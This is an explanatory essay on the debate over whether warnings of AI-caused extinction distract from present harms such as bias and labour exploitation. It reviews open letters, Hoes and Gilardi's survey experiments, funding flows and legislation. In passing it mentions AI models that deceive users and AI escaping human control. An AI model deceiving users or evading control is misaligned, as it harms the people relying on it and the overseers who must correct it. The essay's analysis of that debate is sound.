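In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said AI's harms are "real and present" and result from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

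Tech experts whose research was cited in a letter calling for an AI pause agreed with some of its proposals, such as ways to tell AI-made media from real media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They also objected to language that treats software as if it had a mind, because such language shifts responsibility away from the people who build the software.

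*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the image of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

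Critics argue that extinction talk flatters AI companies, since a technology powerful enough to kill everyone must also be worth a lot of money. Yet executives have also argued that such talk distracts from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. A company facing a strict law on catastrophic risk has as much reason to change the subject as one facing a discrimination lawsuit, so who benefits from a warning is poor evidence of whether it is true.

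The argument leads to three predictions, depending on whom extinction stories distract. If they distract readers, people who see them should worry less about bias or lost jobs, which a survey experiment can test. If they distract donors, grants for work on present harms should shrink, or grow more slowly than they otherwise would have. If they distract legislators, there should be fewer laws and hearings on present harms. Each prediction needs its own test, because evidence about readers is weak evidence about donors or legislators.

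### Replies to the argument

Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. They also pointed out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company that talks up the dangers of its products risks frightening voters into demanding regulation now.

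The researchers conceded that some distraction was possible, especially if companies spoke only about imaginary future systems. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. Even if ChatGPT caused most of the investment, the warnings could still have added to it.

Another reply is that present and future dangers have the same causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI can make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group that criticises the focus on extinction, describes one way this could happen in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that weakened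 democracies could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat.

The remedies may overlap too. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law that let outside researchers test a model before its release could reveal both discrimination and a tendency to deceive users. But the overlap is incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased text from a model's training data might make the model much fairer without helping to prevent a loss of control.

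Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and think it is the deeper reason cooperation fails. If the assumed future population is large enough, reducing the risk of extinction always outweighs reducing present harms. For example, if the future could contain a trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, which would outweigh a policy that saves 10,000 people today.

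This is a strong objection to that kind of calculation, but fear of extinction doesn't depend on it. A 1 percent chance that AI would kill everyone alive today would mean an expected toll of about 80 million people, without counting future generations. The dispute is then about the probability. Müller and Spielkamp rightly say that experts' estimates are personal judgements, unlike the measured odds of a coin toss, but so is a critic's estimate that the probability is close to zero.

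In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to Nature's editorial, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The reply also describes how crowding out could work in reverse. It calls The Washington Post dismissive for describing extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoting critics who compared the concern to a religion. Readers who learn about AI's dangers only from stories about biased software might likewise conclude that nothing worse can happen.

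Some critics think both sides exaggerate. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a newsletter post about the 2023 letter, said that worries about extinction had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources. But it also doubted two nearer-term fears, that AI would produce floods of propaganda and that it would eliminate all jobs. It argued that propaganda is easy to write but hard to get people to see. The post was more concerned about careless use of AI, such as the 77 financial articles that the technology site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which contained errors. AI models have improved greatly since then, so its doubts about job losses are now less convincing than its point about propaganda.

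*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither framing adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence about readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced each sample by gender and political ideology, and let each person take part only once.

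| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with their opening text: one group's were about existential risks, another's about immediate risks and the third's about AI's benefits. A fourth group, the control, saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the groups' answers.

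Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

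The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
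| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the last seven changes should have been negative, but six were positive, though most of those were too small to distinguish from chance.

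The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and which Study 3 did not reproduce. The 95 percent confidence interval for Study 3's result, calculated from the published P-value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than a fifth of a point is unlikely among people like its participants. Study 2 differed from Study 3 in ways that might matter, since half its participants were British and each participant rated one statement per category instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge the mixed results and conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

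In Study 3, all four groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because an existential harm would be a disaster for all of humanity. Some participants may not have taken the question literally, or may have given both outcomes close to the highest score.

The ratings also didn't force participants to choose between risks. Someone could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor with one free reporter has to pick a story. The researchers did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which is a harder test, but their main results use the separate ratings. They also measured opinions soon after participants had read five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of months of such coverage. One group saw headlines about immediate harms, but the main article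 gives no figure for whether these reduced worry about extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the finding as evidence that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. It objected to Emma Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, but added that her scepticism made bias in favour of the result less likely. Her co-author Fabrizio Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

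The experiments do not show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, since readers may keep worrying about biased software while officials stop working on it.

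*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a Swedish study, offers some evidence about editors. It covers newspapers' opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023, where a search found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three academics recorded whether each article emphasised short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. From 2022 onwards the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, even though the period included the open letter and the extinction statement. That counts slightly against crowding out. But 74 opinion pieces from one country are a small sample, and short-term risks might have got even more space without the argument about extinction.

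### Did either group of donors lose money to the other?

Publicly reported funding grew for both groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and two other foundations. Ford's share was $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, Ford gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, raising its yearly support by about two-thirds. The foundations' joint commitments on AI also grew, from $27 million in 2017 to $500 million in 2025. On the other side, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

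One framing could have crowded out the other even though support for both grew. All kinds of interest in AI rose after ChatGPT, and work on present harms might have received even more support if nobody had mentioned extinction. But critics who say that money was diverted have not pointed to a grant that a foundation moved from one cause to the other. AI Snake Oil, for example, cites no such grant.

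Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That figure shows that longtermists have large budgets, but it doesn't show that anyone else lost money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. Without that fear, they might have spent the money on global health, another of their causes, rather than on algorithmic bias.

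According to DAIR, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks, to the eugenics movement, and say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups while their makers use the language of "safety". According to a summary of their argument by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, billionaires including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen have put tens of billions of dollars into the ideologies behind this goal. Because the list includes people who build AI, fund warnings about it or oppose regulating it, the total is a poor measure of donations for work on catastrophic risk.

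Competition is more likely where both causes draw on the same budget, such as that of a university department or a donor like Omidyar Network, which has interests in both. Both kinds of critics may also lose funding to AI enthusiasts. By 2023 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, had announced $125 million for AI research and $148 million to help scientists use AI, together about ten times the 2017 fund.

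### Legislators' time

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe but said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and material that sexually exploits children.

Government actions in 2023 and 2024 give the argument limited support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He vetoed it partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and he also feared it would hold back innovation.

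The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics, because it concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally deal with global threats, as climate summits deal with warming and leave local air pollution to others. This is reasonable, but discrimination by software sold worldwide is not a local problem.

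Müller and Spielkamp add a case from the US Senate. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the chamber's work on AI policy. The placement gave people with ties to the donor access to an influential senator, but it does not show that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result. Comparing his office with offices that had no such fellow would be a better test.

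### Relations between the camps in 2025 and 2026

Groups that fear a catastrophe have found practical reasons to talk about the present. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. The researchers found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, has turned to popular video makers to reach the public. Its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one collaboration it paid for had 1.6 million.

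The clearest example of cooperation is a March 2026 declaration, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Its 33 principles (34 according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026)) include human control over AI, limits on concentrated power, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some serious cases. Supporters ranged from trade unions and progressive groups to evangelical leaders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

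The people who endorsed it included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now. In 2023 Whittaker had compared fear of extinction to a ghost story that was hijacking the debate about regulation. Her endorsement doesn't mean she has changed her mind, since someone who worries only about corporate power could accept most of the principles.

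Others remain hostile. Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. In September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, The Intercept and Gebru again called talk of extinction a diversion.

People who fear advanced AI also quarrel among themselves. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Gebru makes a similar complaint about the people who finance AI, though she does not share the fear of superintelligence. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, described the debate as a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of a clash between two sides.

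The tech-accountability foundations say little about catastrophic risk, and Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Open Society appear not to have published a view on how likely it is. Ford's grant to train journalists aims to turn policymakers away from "hypothetical scenarios", which suggests that Ford gives such risks a low priority. Omidyar Network has come closest to the other camp, because Mike Kubzansky, its longtime chief executive, endorsed the March 2026 declaration. But Hardin lists him among the individuals and does not name Omidyar Network among the supporting organisations. The declaration's call for human control over AI is also broad enough to cover both a warehouse worker managed by an algorithm and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.
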